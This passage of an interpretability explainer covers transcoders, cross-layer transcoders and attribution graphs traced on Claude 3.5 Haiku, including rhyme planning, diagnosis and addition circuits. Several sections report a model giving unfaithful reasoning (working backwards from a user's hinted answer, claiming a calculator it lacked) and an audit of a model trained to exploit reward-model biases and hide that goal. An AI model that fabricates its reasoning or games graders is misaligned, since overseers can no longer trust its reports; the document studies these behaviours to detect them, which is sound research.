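dᵤ · eᵥ is an exact property of two transcoders, but it describes the language model only if the transcoders' features correspond to something the MLP layers compute. In an ordinary model, nobody knows the true features to compare them with. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a model whose neurons can serve as the true features because they are mostly interpretable. The model has five layers, was trained on children's stories, and allows only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at once.

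Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer and looked for the learned direction closest to each neuron's output direction. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. The transcoder's reconstruction error was also about a quarter as large. This is surprising because the SAE receives the output it has to rebuild, and that output is the kind of sparse sum that SAEs assume. They argue that an SAE can succeed with any convenient set of directions, while a transcoder also has to learn which inputs turn each neuron on. Even the transcoder's match was well short of perfect, though the model was small and designed to be easy to decompose.

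Evidence from ordinary models is less reassuring. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many features closely matched a single neuron in both encoder and decoder, and in late layers such features often accounted for over half of all feature activity. A connection between two of these features is close to a connection between two of the model's own neurons. The remaining features varied more between training runs, and their slopes didn't match the MLP layer's, though many were interpretable.

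A fixed connection involving one of these other features might therefore change if someone retrained the transcoder. Some of the connections may also just be interference from superposition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* similarly warns that a transcoder can predict well by using shortcuts that the original layer doesn't use. One proposed remedy is to penalise differences between the transcoder's slopes and the MLP layer's slopes during training, so that the two respond similarly to small changes in their input as well as produce similar outputs.

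## Which steps led to one answer

A list of fixed connections doesn't show which ones mattered for a particular answer, so researchers have to trace the answer back through the layers to the words of the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues do this with an attribution graph. Most of its nodes are features that were active on one prompt, and its edges are their direct contributions to one another and to the next token. The best-known examples come from a companion paper by the same team at Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces answers given by Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight production model.

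### A transcoder that spans layers

An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. Models often strengthen the same piece of information over several layers, so separate transcoders tend to learn near-copies of one feature. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from per-layer transcoders contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. If a transcoder had missed one of them, the path would have broken and nobody could have traced it further back.

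Ameisen and colleagues avoid much of this repetition with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer, but can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The imitation of the MLP output at layer l is

ŷₗ = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢₗ,

where the sum runs over all features that read at layer l or earlier, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢₗ is the vector it writes to layer l. The training loss is the same kind as for an ordinary transcoder, but summed over all the layers.

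The CLT reduced the Copenhagen chain to features in the first layer. For a capital-city analogy, the average path from the prompt to the output was 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. A shorter path is easier to read but may not be the one the model takes. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two reinforce each other through the later layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction, so if it also happens in the original model, the CLT graph misrepresents the mechanism.

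CLTs are also large and take a lot of compute to train. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT of 5 million features for an open model with nine billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a common data-centre chip.

### Matching the model on one prompt

Replacing all the MLP layers with the CLT gives the replacement model. Its errors compound from layer to layer, and it often predicts a different token from the original model. To study a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which matches the original exactly on that prompt.

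To build the local replacement model, researchers first run the original model on the prompt. At every layer and position, they add a fixed error term equal to whatever the CLT fails to reproduce, much as Marks and colleagues did with SAEs. They also copy the original attention patterns and the numbers that layer normalisation divides the stream by, and hold both constant. This model then has the same activity and logits as the original on this prompt, and the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold.

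### Nodes, edges and pruning

An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t).

As with ordinary transcoders, the effect of a source feature s on a target t is the strength of s times a weight. Here the weight is the sum over all routes from s to t, both directly along the residual stream and through attention heads. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one.

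The full graph is far too large to read, so the next step is to keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output, including influence through other nodes. Ameisen and colleagues replace every edge with its absolute value, so that inhibition counts as much as excitation. They then divide the edges into each node by their total, which turns them into shares that add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its shares, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If the matrix A contains the shares, the influence of every node on every other is

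B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where A covers paths of one step, A² paths of two steps, and so on.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the logit of "Austin" receives 3 from a Texas feature and −1 from a second feature. Their shares, by absolute value, are 0.75 and 0.25. The token "Dallas" supplies 0.8 of the Texas feature's input, and an error node supplies the remaining 0.2. The second feature gets half its input from "Dallas" and half from "capital".

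| Node | Paths to the output | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 0.8 × 0.75 and 0.5 × 0.25 | 0.725 |
| "capital" | 0.5 × 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Error node | 0.2 × 0.75 | 0.15 |

"Dallas" has no direct edge to the output in this example, so a ranking by direct edges would have discarded it.

By default, the method keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. For one prompt that called for an acronym, this left 55 nodes. Raising the node threshold to 95% would have left 236, and lowering it to 70% would have left 27. Ameisen and colleagues chose the defaults by hand to balance detail against readability, and they describe the choice as arbitrary.

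People then inspect the remaining features, label them, and group those that play the same role into supernodes. The simple diagrams in the papers show these groups, so they leave out much of the detail that remains after pruning.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, but it would give the same answer if it had memorised the completion from a similar sentence in training.

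In the graph, two chains of features lead to the answer. One starts at "Dallas", whose features activate features for Texas. The other starts at "capital", whose features activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both have direct edges to the logit of "Austin", and both also feed a "say Austin" group that raises that logit.

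Features for Dallas also have direct positive edges to features for Austin. This shortcut bypasses Texas, roughly as a memorised association would. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses both two-step reasoning and the shortcut on this prompt, so both hypotheses are partly right.

The researchers tested the two chains by inhibiting groups of features in the original model, which meant setting them to a negative multiple of their usual strength.

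| Group inhibited | Groups that weakened | Group that stayed about the same |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas, "say Austin" | "say a capital" |
| capital | "say a capital", "say Austin" | Texas |

We would expect this pattern from two separate chains that meet late. The outputs also made sense, since the model named other state capitals when the Dallas group was inhibited and gave completions that weren't capitals when "say a capital" was inhibited.

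The researchers labeled and grouped the features before running these tests, so it is less likely that they chose the groups to fit the results. But some of the agreement comes from the procedure itself. An intervention holds the model's activity across a range of layers at values calculated from the graph's direct effects, so any change within that range is bound to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

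For their most convincing test, the researchers first traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a matching graph, with California features where the Texas features had been. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is stronger evidence than the graph because it takes place in the original model, whose later layers produced the new answer. The graph describes an imitation of that model, and the imitation might reach "Austin" by steps that the original never takes.

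Replacing the Texas features with California features gives stronger evidence than inhibiting the Texas features, because it tests a more specific prediction. Disrupting almost anything that supports "Austin" could make the model say something else. But neither "Sacramento" nor California appears in the prompt. "Sacramento" is the natural answer if the later layers look up the capital of whichever state the features represent, while a memorised link between Dallas and Austin gives no reason to expect it.

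Even so, the swap doesn't show how much the Texas step normally contributes. Researchers choose how strongly to activate the new features, and strong enough activation could outweigh the shortcut even if the shortcut matters a good deal on the unaltered prompt. Swaps that injected features for places other than US states needed stronger activation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into the circuit.

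### Planning a rhyme

A language model writes one token at a time, so it could improvise the second line of a couplet and look for a rhyme only at the last word. It could also choose the rhyme first and write the line to fit. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, the path to "rabbit" led back to the line break between the two lines. There, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". If the model had been improvising, the features that combine rhyme and meaning to select "rabbit" should have appeared at the end of the second line.

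When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit". When they injected a feature for "green" from a different poem, the line ended with "green" and no longer rhymed. The same kind of change at other tokens did not affect the last word. The "rabbit" features also influenced earlier words in the line by promoting features for comparisons, which promoted "like".

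The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about the silver moon's gentle light, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

Improvisation can't easily explain why a change at the line break affects both a word several tokens later and the words leading up to it. It is less clear how often the model plans without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the CLT may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned. Later work has studied this question in other models with per-layer transcoders, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues that this kind of planning appears as models get larger.

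### Diagnosing a patient

In another prompt, a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model has to name one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answer was "visual disturbances", followed by "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt doesn't mention.

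*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes two ways the model could have reached this answer. If it relied on which words tend to occur together in medical text, the edges should run straight from the listed symptoms to "visual disturbances". If it identified the disease first, the edges should pass through features for preeclampsia.

The important paths passed through features for preeclampsia. Pregnancy features contributed most to these, followed by blood pressure features, and the preeclampsia features in turn activated features for other symptoms of the condition. A weaker set of features represented disorders of the bile ducts and gallbladder, a reasonable alternative diagnosis. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the preeclampsia features, the model's top answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders. Like "Sacramento",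 the new answer is evidence for a specific intermediate step, in this case that the model represents a diagnosis before it produces a symptom.

This was a textbook case, but the results for a similar one were less clear. For a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure received input from the listed symptoms, as expected. Features for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) also promoted the answer, but received only weak input from any of the symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses.

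### Working back from a hint

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Each written step might lead to the next, or the model might start from an answer it has been given and invent steps that lead there.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a question that required it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. The model can't calculate this cosine directly. They also wrote in the prompt that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. In its written reasoning, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the product exactly 4.

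The graph for the "8" contained features for the 4 in the hint and for the upcoming multiplication by 5. These fed a feature for dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8. So the model had worked backwards from the suggested answer, although its text presented the steps in the usual order. Inhibiting the features for 4, 5 or the division moved the model away from 0.8.

A further test, which didn't involve features, varied the answer suggested in the hint. If the model works backwards, changing the hint should change the intermediate step. The written reasoning consistently ended at the suggested answer. The researchers repeated the test with an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, for which the graph showed the model computing the square root of 64. On this problem, the model reached the correct answer every time, whatever the hint.

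This last test would have exposed the dependence on the hint even without a graph. The graph added the specific mechanism, division by 5. But it didn't show why the model used the hint, because that depends on attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

Without a hint, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation. This absence is weaker evidence than the division feature, because the model could have done a calculation in the part of its activity that the CLT doesn't capture.

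### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even these cases explain only a small fraction of what the model does. They are good evidence that particular mechanisms exist in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they provide very little evidence about how common those mechanisms are, and the sample is biased toward behaviour that the tools capture well.

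Tracing can fail when the text is unusual. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace a model's refusal of a request for password-stealing software, in which the user had scrambled the spelling and capital letters. They couldn't find where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

Reading a graph also takes time. Lindsey and colleagues report that an experienced person can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and work out the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests. Anthropic estimates a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, but modern models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

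### Looking for hidden motives

A method that works on a quarter of prompts could still be useful for auditing if it sometimes uncovers reasons that a model's answers conceal. Lindsey and colleagues tried it on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, the automatic graders used in training. One supposed bias was a preference for poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. Training had also discouraged the model from revealing this goal.

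A feature that represented the graders' biases was active in all 100 short chat conversations that researchers tested, but in only one of the 100 when they removed the chat format. In one example, a request for a poem, this feature and related ones helped trigger an extra verse. Inhibiting them cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

The graph for another biased answer looked different. The model said "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, a habit it had learned directly in training. The bias features contributed only weakly to this answer, while ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, contributed more strongly through direct connections to "chocolate". Someone who saw only the two outputs might have attributed both to the hidden goal. The bias features still affected the answer, since inhibiting them changed it to "vegetables".

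The researchers knew about the goal before they started, which made the problem easier than a real audit. They also warn that finding nothing in such a search is only modest evidence that a model is safe, because the method could easily miss the relevant computation. Anthropic has since experimented with attribution graphs and other interpretability methods for its alignment assessment of a newer production model, Claude Opus 4.6, according to the model's February 2026 system card.

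### Images and other models

Researchers outside Anthropic can now make their own graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making graphs of open models and a website for exploring them, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training CLTs.

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Gemma 3 4B, an open model that accepts images as well as text and converts each image into 256 tokens. They trained a separate transcoder for each of the model's 34 layers and traced the steps behind its answers about pictures. Features that combined what something looks like with what it means appeared only from about layer 20.

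They also ran an experiment similar to the Texas swap. Given a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet", they suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those found with a picture of Earth. The later features and the output changed to ones related to Earth. This is weaker evidence than the Texas swap because they intervened on a version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers. The result shows that this modified model uses these features, but not whether the original model does.

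In one example, a model makes the familiar mistake of counting five fingers in a picture of a six-fingered hand. In the graph, general features for hands strongly activated features for "five", while visual features for the digit 6 stayed as weak as those for unrelated numbers. The model has features for counting objects in pictures, but the association between hands and five seems to have outweighed them.

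The time required is a serious obstacle. Computing a graph for a simple question took 20 minutes on one H100, but identifying what roughly 1,000 of its features responded to took 20 hours. Many of the visual features were near-duplicates, and Yang and colleagues think cross-layer transcoders might reduce this duplication. They traced a single model and relied on people to find the circuits, so they offer no overall measure of accuracy.

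*DifFRACT* reports that in image generators, the contributions shift from the stream that carries the text to the stream that carries the image as the picture develops. The paper also used its graphs to choose which features to edit when correcting a model's preference for certain colours. These edits worked more often than edits to features that were merely active together, and they destroyed the object less often, but in one of the three generators tested they destroyed about a third of the objects.

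A graph can also describe the difference between two models. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces only the features that distinguish a reasoning model from its base model. It treats the base model as a medium through which those features interact, so the graph's edges include indirect effects through the base model's MLP layers. Ordinary attribution graphs would break these effects down into separate steps.

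### Detecting misleading reasoning automatically

The backward-reasoning case required experts to study a single prompt. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the comparison between a model's written reasoning and its internal steps, using Llama 3.1 8B.

For each sentence of the reasoning, the detector selects a few tokens that the model was uncertain about and whose replacement would change what follows. It traces a small attribution graph for those tokens only, and a neural network compresses each graph into a vector. The detector then builds two larger graphs with sentences as nodes, one from these vectors and the other from the model's activity averaged over each written sentence. If the two larger graphs differ by more than a set amount, the detector classifies the reasoning as unfaithful.

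The detector's accuracy was between 69% and 78% on four sets of questions, covering logic, common misconceptions, mathematics and biology. A language model that judged only the written text scored between 53% and 74%. The detector's advantage was about 16 points on logic and 17 on misconceptions, but only a few points on mathematics. Detectors trained on one subject often did poorly when mathematics was involved.

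These results suggest that the graphs contain some information that the text lacks. But the labels treated as correct came from people who looked for visible signs of unfaithful reasoning, such as steps that merely justify an answer already chosen, and nobody had checked what the model did internally. The detector could therefore be learning to predict human judgements about text, with the graphs as extra data. And because the detector reduces each graph to a vector, users can't use it to find which step was misleading, as they could with the feature for dividing 4 by 5.

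### Whether a model understands

In September 2026, Queloz and Beckmann argued that evidence of this kind bears on whether a model understands what it is talking about. They imagine a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis in a puzzling case. A score of 95% on a medical benchmark isn't enough, because the model might have reached it with shortcuts that fail on unusual patients. The doctor needs to know how the model arrived at the diagnosis.

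On their account, saying that a model understands something is a claim about its internal organisation. The model's features and connections must correspond to the relevant facts and dependencies in the subject. The model must also use them reliably when needed, and they must control the output. Their first example is the path through preeclampsia, because the connections between its features resemble the real connections between the disease and its symptoms.

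The Dallas prompt is harder to interpret because a sound route and a shortcut support the same answer. Queloz and Beckmann think this is typical of language models, whose outputs come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality. So a model may answer correctly without relying much on its sound mechanism, or it may have a sound mechanism and still answer wrongly. The six-fingered hand may be an example of such an error, if the model can count fingers but a stronger association determines its answer.

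A sceptic could accept all these findings and still refuse to use the word "understanding". The sceptic would say that the model only matches patterns, some of which follow the structure of the subject while others don't. Queloz and Beckmann reply that anyone who draws this distinction, and trusts the model accordingly, is still using the concept of understanding under another name. This is a good reply to someone who wants to know when to rely on a model, but it will not persuade those who think understanding requires more than reliable internal structure.

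A graph covers one answer to one prompt, and Queloz and Beckmann accept that the preeclampsia connections justify trust only in similar diagnoses. To justify broader trust, researchers would have to find a mechanism that works the same way across many different inputs.

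## Which connections hold across inputs

An attribution graph describes a local circuit, one that holds for a single prompt. On another prompt, different features are active, attention patterns differ, and an important edge may be missing. A global circuit consists of connections that work the same way whenever their features are active, so researchers should be able to read it from the model's fixed weights. Ameisen and colleagues regard global circuits as the field's ultimate goal and acknowledge that their graphs do not reach it. The most detailed global circuit they found is the one Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add two-digit numbers.

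### Virtual weights between cross-layer features

The virtual weight between two ordinary transcoder features, dᵤ · eᵥ, involves a single decoder. A cross-layer feature has one for each layer it writes to, so the formula adds up all those that take effect before the second feature reads the stream:

V(s→t) = (Σₗ dₛₗ) · eₜ

Here dₛₗ is the vector that the source feature s writes to layer l, and eₜ is the encoder of the target feature t. If the source reads at layer 3 and the target at layer 6, the sum covers what the source writes to layers 3, 4 and 5.

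Unlike an edge in an attribution graph, V leaves out the effect one feature has on the other through attention heads, because that effect changes with the attention pattern.

### Large weights that do nothing

Any two features in different layers have a virtual weight, whether or not they ever work together. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than a CLT has features, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles to each other, and most of their dot products are nonzero. Weights that exist only for this reason are called interference weights.

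The earlier example of three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart, shows the problem. Suppose a network only has to pass each feature through those two dimensions unchanged. Ideally, each feature would connect to itself with a weight of 1 and to the others with a weight of 0. The actual weights are the dot products of the directions, so each feature connects to itself with a weight of 1 but to the others with a weight of −0.5. The −0.5 is a side effect of fitting three features into two dimensions.

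*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal and preliminary note, studied a larger version with 100 features in 20 dimensions, trained twice from different random starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The small logit weights of Bricken and colleagues' twin features differed in the same way. In a more complicated toy circuit, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not have separated the two kinds.

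In their 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues looked at a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of the features with the largest virtual weights to it were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. They also sampled 1,000 features and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. Those connections probably never affected the model on that text, although a longer search might find rare cases where some of them do.

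Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference in connections that involve no learned features, so badly learned features can't be the only cause of these odd connections. They trained a one-layer transformer and computed the virtual weights directly connecting each input token to each logit. The largest weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight can only make predictions worse, but it does little damage because other paths through the model push the logit of "utions" back down.

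### Ranking connections by how often they matter

One remedy is to combine the weights with statistics on which features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues call their version target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

TWERA(s→t) = (E[aₛ aₜ] / E[aₜ]) × V(s→t)

Here aₛ and aₜ are the strengths of the source and the target, and E is the average over a large body of text. The fraction is the source's average strength, with each token weighted by the target's strength there. A source that is never active with the target gets a score of zero, however large its virtual weight. TWERA gives less influence to tokens where the target is only weakly active, because weak activity is often polysemantic.

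The following invented numbers show how the score changes the ranking of four sources.

| Source feature | Virtual weight | Weighted average strength | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related to the target | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Never active with the target | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Active on most text | 0.05 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Always switches the target off | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA worked fairly well for the game feature. A second game-name feature and one for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top of the list, while many unrelated features dropped out.

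The last two rows of the table show TWERA's drawbacks. Ameisen and colleagues found that many connections with extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA scores, so the ranking depends heavily on which features are active together, not just on how the network connects them. The score also misses inhibition. If one feature reliably prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together, and TWERA can't distinguish this important connection from interference.

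A more direct test is to remove each connection and see whether the model's predictions get worse. Olah and colleagues consider this impractical for large models because the number of connections grows with the square of the number of features.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Another way to avoid interference is to study only the features involved in a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues used the 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" in which a and b each range from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's strength at the equals sign on a 100-by-100 grid, with one square per prompt. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 appears as regularly spaced dots. Within this task, the plot completely describes when the feature is active.

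The attribution graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. Each goes from features for a single number, through "lookup" features for a combination of two numbers, to features for the sum. In the table, an underscore stands for any preceding digits.

| Path | Single number | Combination | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | ends in 9 | _6 + _9 | ends in 5 |
| Approximate size | near 57 | near 36 + near 60 | near 92 |

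One path estimates the sum at about 92, and the other gives its last digit, 5. Neither is enough to give the answer, but together they determine 95, because any ten consecutive numbers include only one that ends in 5. Both paths feed into features for sums ending in 95. These features and the earlier sum features promote the answer. A third path, of intermediate precision, also contributes.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do on paper. But the graph for this longer prompt contained the same addition features as before, which don't implement that method.

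### Why addition needs an intermediate step

Features for single numbers can't feed directly into a feature for sums ending in 5, because of what Ameisen and colleagues call the parallelogram constraint.

Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum of separate contributions. If p(x) is the total contribution from the first number, q(y) the total from the second, and c a constant, the input is

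h(x, y) = p(x) + q(y) + c.

For any four numbers x, y, z and w, it follows that

h(x, y) + h(z, w) = h(x, w) + h(z, y),

because both sides equal p(x) + p(z) + q(y) + q(w) + 2c. If the feature is active on x + y and on z + w, both terms on the left are above the threshold. At least one term on the right must then be above it too. So a feature that fired on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, and took its input only from features for single numbers, would also have to fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6.

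Lookup features avoid this problem because each has to recognise only one combination. For example, a feature might receive 1 if the first number ends in 6, receive 1 if the second ends in 9, and have a threshold of 1.5, so that it fires only when both conditions hold. A later feature for sums ending in 5 can take input from the lookup features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and so on, and any one of them is enough to activate it. In effect, the model has memorised the addition table for single digits.

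The constraint applies to both the model's own neurons and CLT features, since both apply a nonlinear function to a sum of inputs. The original model therefore also needs an intermediate step, but the derivation doesn't show that the model uses these particular lookup features.

### What happened when researchers disrupted the paths

To check the graph, Ameisen and colleagues inhibited groups of features in the original model, as in the tests on the Dallas prompt.

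When the researchers inhibited the features for a number ending in 6, the rest of the last-digit path weakened, while the approximate-size path stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, as expected if the last digit came from 9 + 9 and the tens digit stayed the same. By that reasoning, inhibiting the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, from 6 + 6. The model answered 91 instead, and the researchers warn against reading much into either number. Both errors changed only the last digit, which supports the claim that the two paths are separate, but they don't show exactly how the remaining features produced an 8 or a 1.

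Inhibiting the approximate-size features for the two numbers weakened the size path but did not affect the last-digit path. Inhibiting the _6 + _9 lookup features spread the model's likely answers over a range of about five numbers, and inhibiting the feature for sums ending in 95 spread them more widely.

### The same lookup feature in other texts

All these tests used prompts that were explicit sums. Texts that involve addition without a plus sign provide better evidence that the circuit is general. Lindsey and colleagues found the _6 + _9 feature active in a table of astronomical observations. One observation had begun at minute 6, and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45.

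The feature was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The graph for this prediction included five features recognisable from simple sums, along with others related to the journal's founding year. When the researchers replaced the _6 + _9 features with those for _9 + _9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This test is more specific than the one that produced 98 because the researchers chose which sum to insert, and the last digit changed to match it. They don't know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition or how it selects the numbers to add.

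A connection can have the same weight on every input and still play different roles, depending on which other features are active. For the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model correctly predicts 27. The features for 4 + 5 promote the answer 9, as they would in a simple sum. But other features indicate that the expression has a further step, and these and the 4 + 5 features together activate features that lead to 27.

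### Reading the weights for all 10,000 sums

To generalise beyond 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition prompts and examined the virtual weights among them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. Features for single numbers fed lookup features, which fed sum features. Features that promote numbers ending in 5, for example, received input from features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and similar combinations.

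The restriction helped mainly by removing features that play no part in addition, which also removed a vast number of possible interference weights. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, which form about 100 trillion ordered pairs. The map of addition in that model contains 2,931 features, which form fewer than 9 million pairs. The researchers could also use the virtual weights without multiplying them by co-activation statistics, so inhibitory connections kept their full size.

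The plots also helped by showing exactly when each feature is active. With them, researchers can easily judge whether a connection makes sense, whereas they had mislabelled some of the same features when working from samples of text. However, the map covers only one task. For example, it can't show what connects the lookup features to the features for journals and founding years, because the journal and founding-year features are never active on simple sums.

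### Other accounts of addition

Researchers had already found similar rules by studying neurons. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four open models, mainly Llama 3 8B. For each arithmetic operation, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. For example, one neuron is active on subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and promotes numbers in that range.

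They call the result a "bag of heuristics" because several unrelated rules each slightly raise the logit of the right answer. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums the rule applied to, and by less on other sums. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because other rules still supported the right answer. Researchers didn't need features to find rules of this kind. Features mainly helped show how the rules feed into one another, which is why Ameisen and colleagues suggest the phrase "graph of heuristics".

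In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) first examined how GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, represents numbers. They approximated the model's activity for a number with a straight line and four circles, which work like clocks with 2, 5, 10 and 100 hours. On the 10-hour clock, 36 points to 6 and 59 points to 9. Adding the two turns gives 15, the same position as 5. On the 100-hour clock, the turns add up to 95. The 10-hour clock carries the same information as Haiku's last-digit path, and an imprecise reading of the 100-hour clock would give the sum's approximate size.

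One test of whether the model uses this representation was to run the model on a sum with a different first number and insert the activity for the original number. This raised the logit of the original answer by up to 8.3. Inserting only the line-and-clocks approximation raised it by up to 7.2, so the approximation preserves most of the information the model uses for addition. Further tests suggested that attention heads move the two numbers' clocks to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 produce the clocks for the sum, and later layers turn these into an answer.

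What Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate was how the MLP layers combine two clocks into one. They suspect that the layers use identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

Adding separate contributions from a and b can't produce the products in this formula in one step, just as it can't produce a feature for sums of 5. Lookup features are one solution, but finding them in Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't show that GPT-J uses them.

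The two accounts are largely compatible. Ameisen and colleagues describe Haiku's features as roughly high-precision and low-precision versions of the clocks. But some important features in Haiku promote numbers that start with 9 or 95, which the clock account doesn't cover.

### Features for harmful requests

Outside arithmetic, the best-developed example is refusal. Lindsey and colleagues started from a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to harmful requests in general, and used TWERA to look for the features that feed it. Many of these represented particular kinds of harm, such as backdoors in hacked software. The general feature in turn fed features for refusing. The researchers also traced graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals and had strong global connections to one another.

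The features for particular harms mostly respond to ordinary text like that used in a model's initial training, while the general ones mostly respond to users' requests in conversation. Dictionaries trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore suggest that the model learns about separate harms during initial training, and that later training connects them to general features that trigger a refusal.

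This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for addition. A request for help with hacking would often activate both the feature for that particular harm and the feature for harmful requests, even if the connection between them were weak, and TWERA gives high scores to features that are often active together. There is also no complete set of harmful requests on which to plot a feature, as there is for two-digit sums.

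### Why most global connections remain hard to read

Ameisen and colleagues found most global connections difficult to understand. Besides interference, a major reason is that virtual weights leave out attention. Researchers could compute a separate weight for every route through an attention head, but they would still need to know when each head attends to the right place. They would also have to account for information that passes through several heads in a row.

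Removing interference may not be enough even in a very small model. Turner and colleagues wrote out all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits in their one-layer transformer. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections. They estimated how much each connection affects the output and removed those with the least effect. Removing 70% raised the prediction loss, initially about 3.3, by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1.

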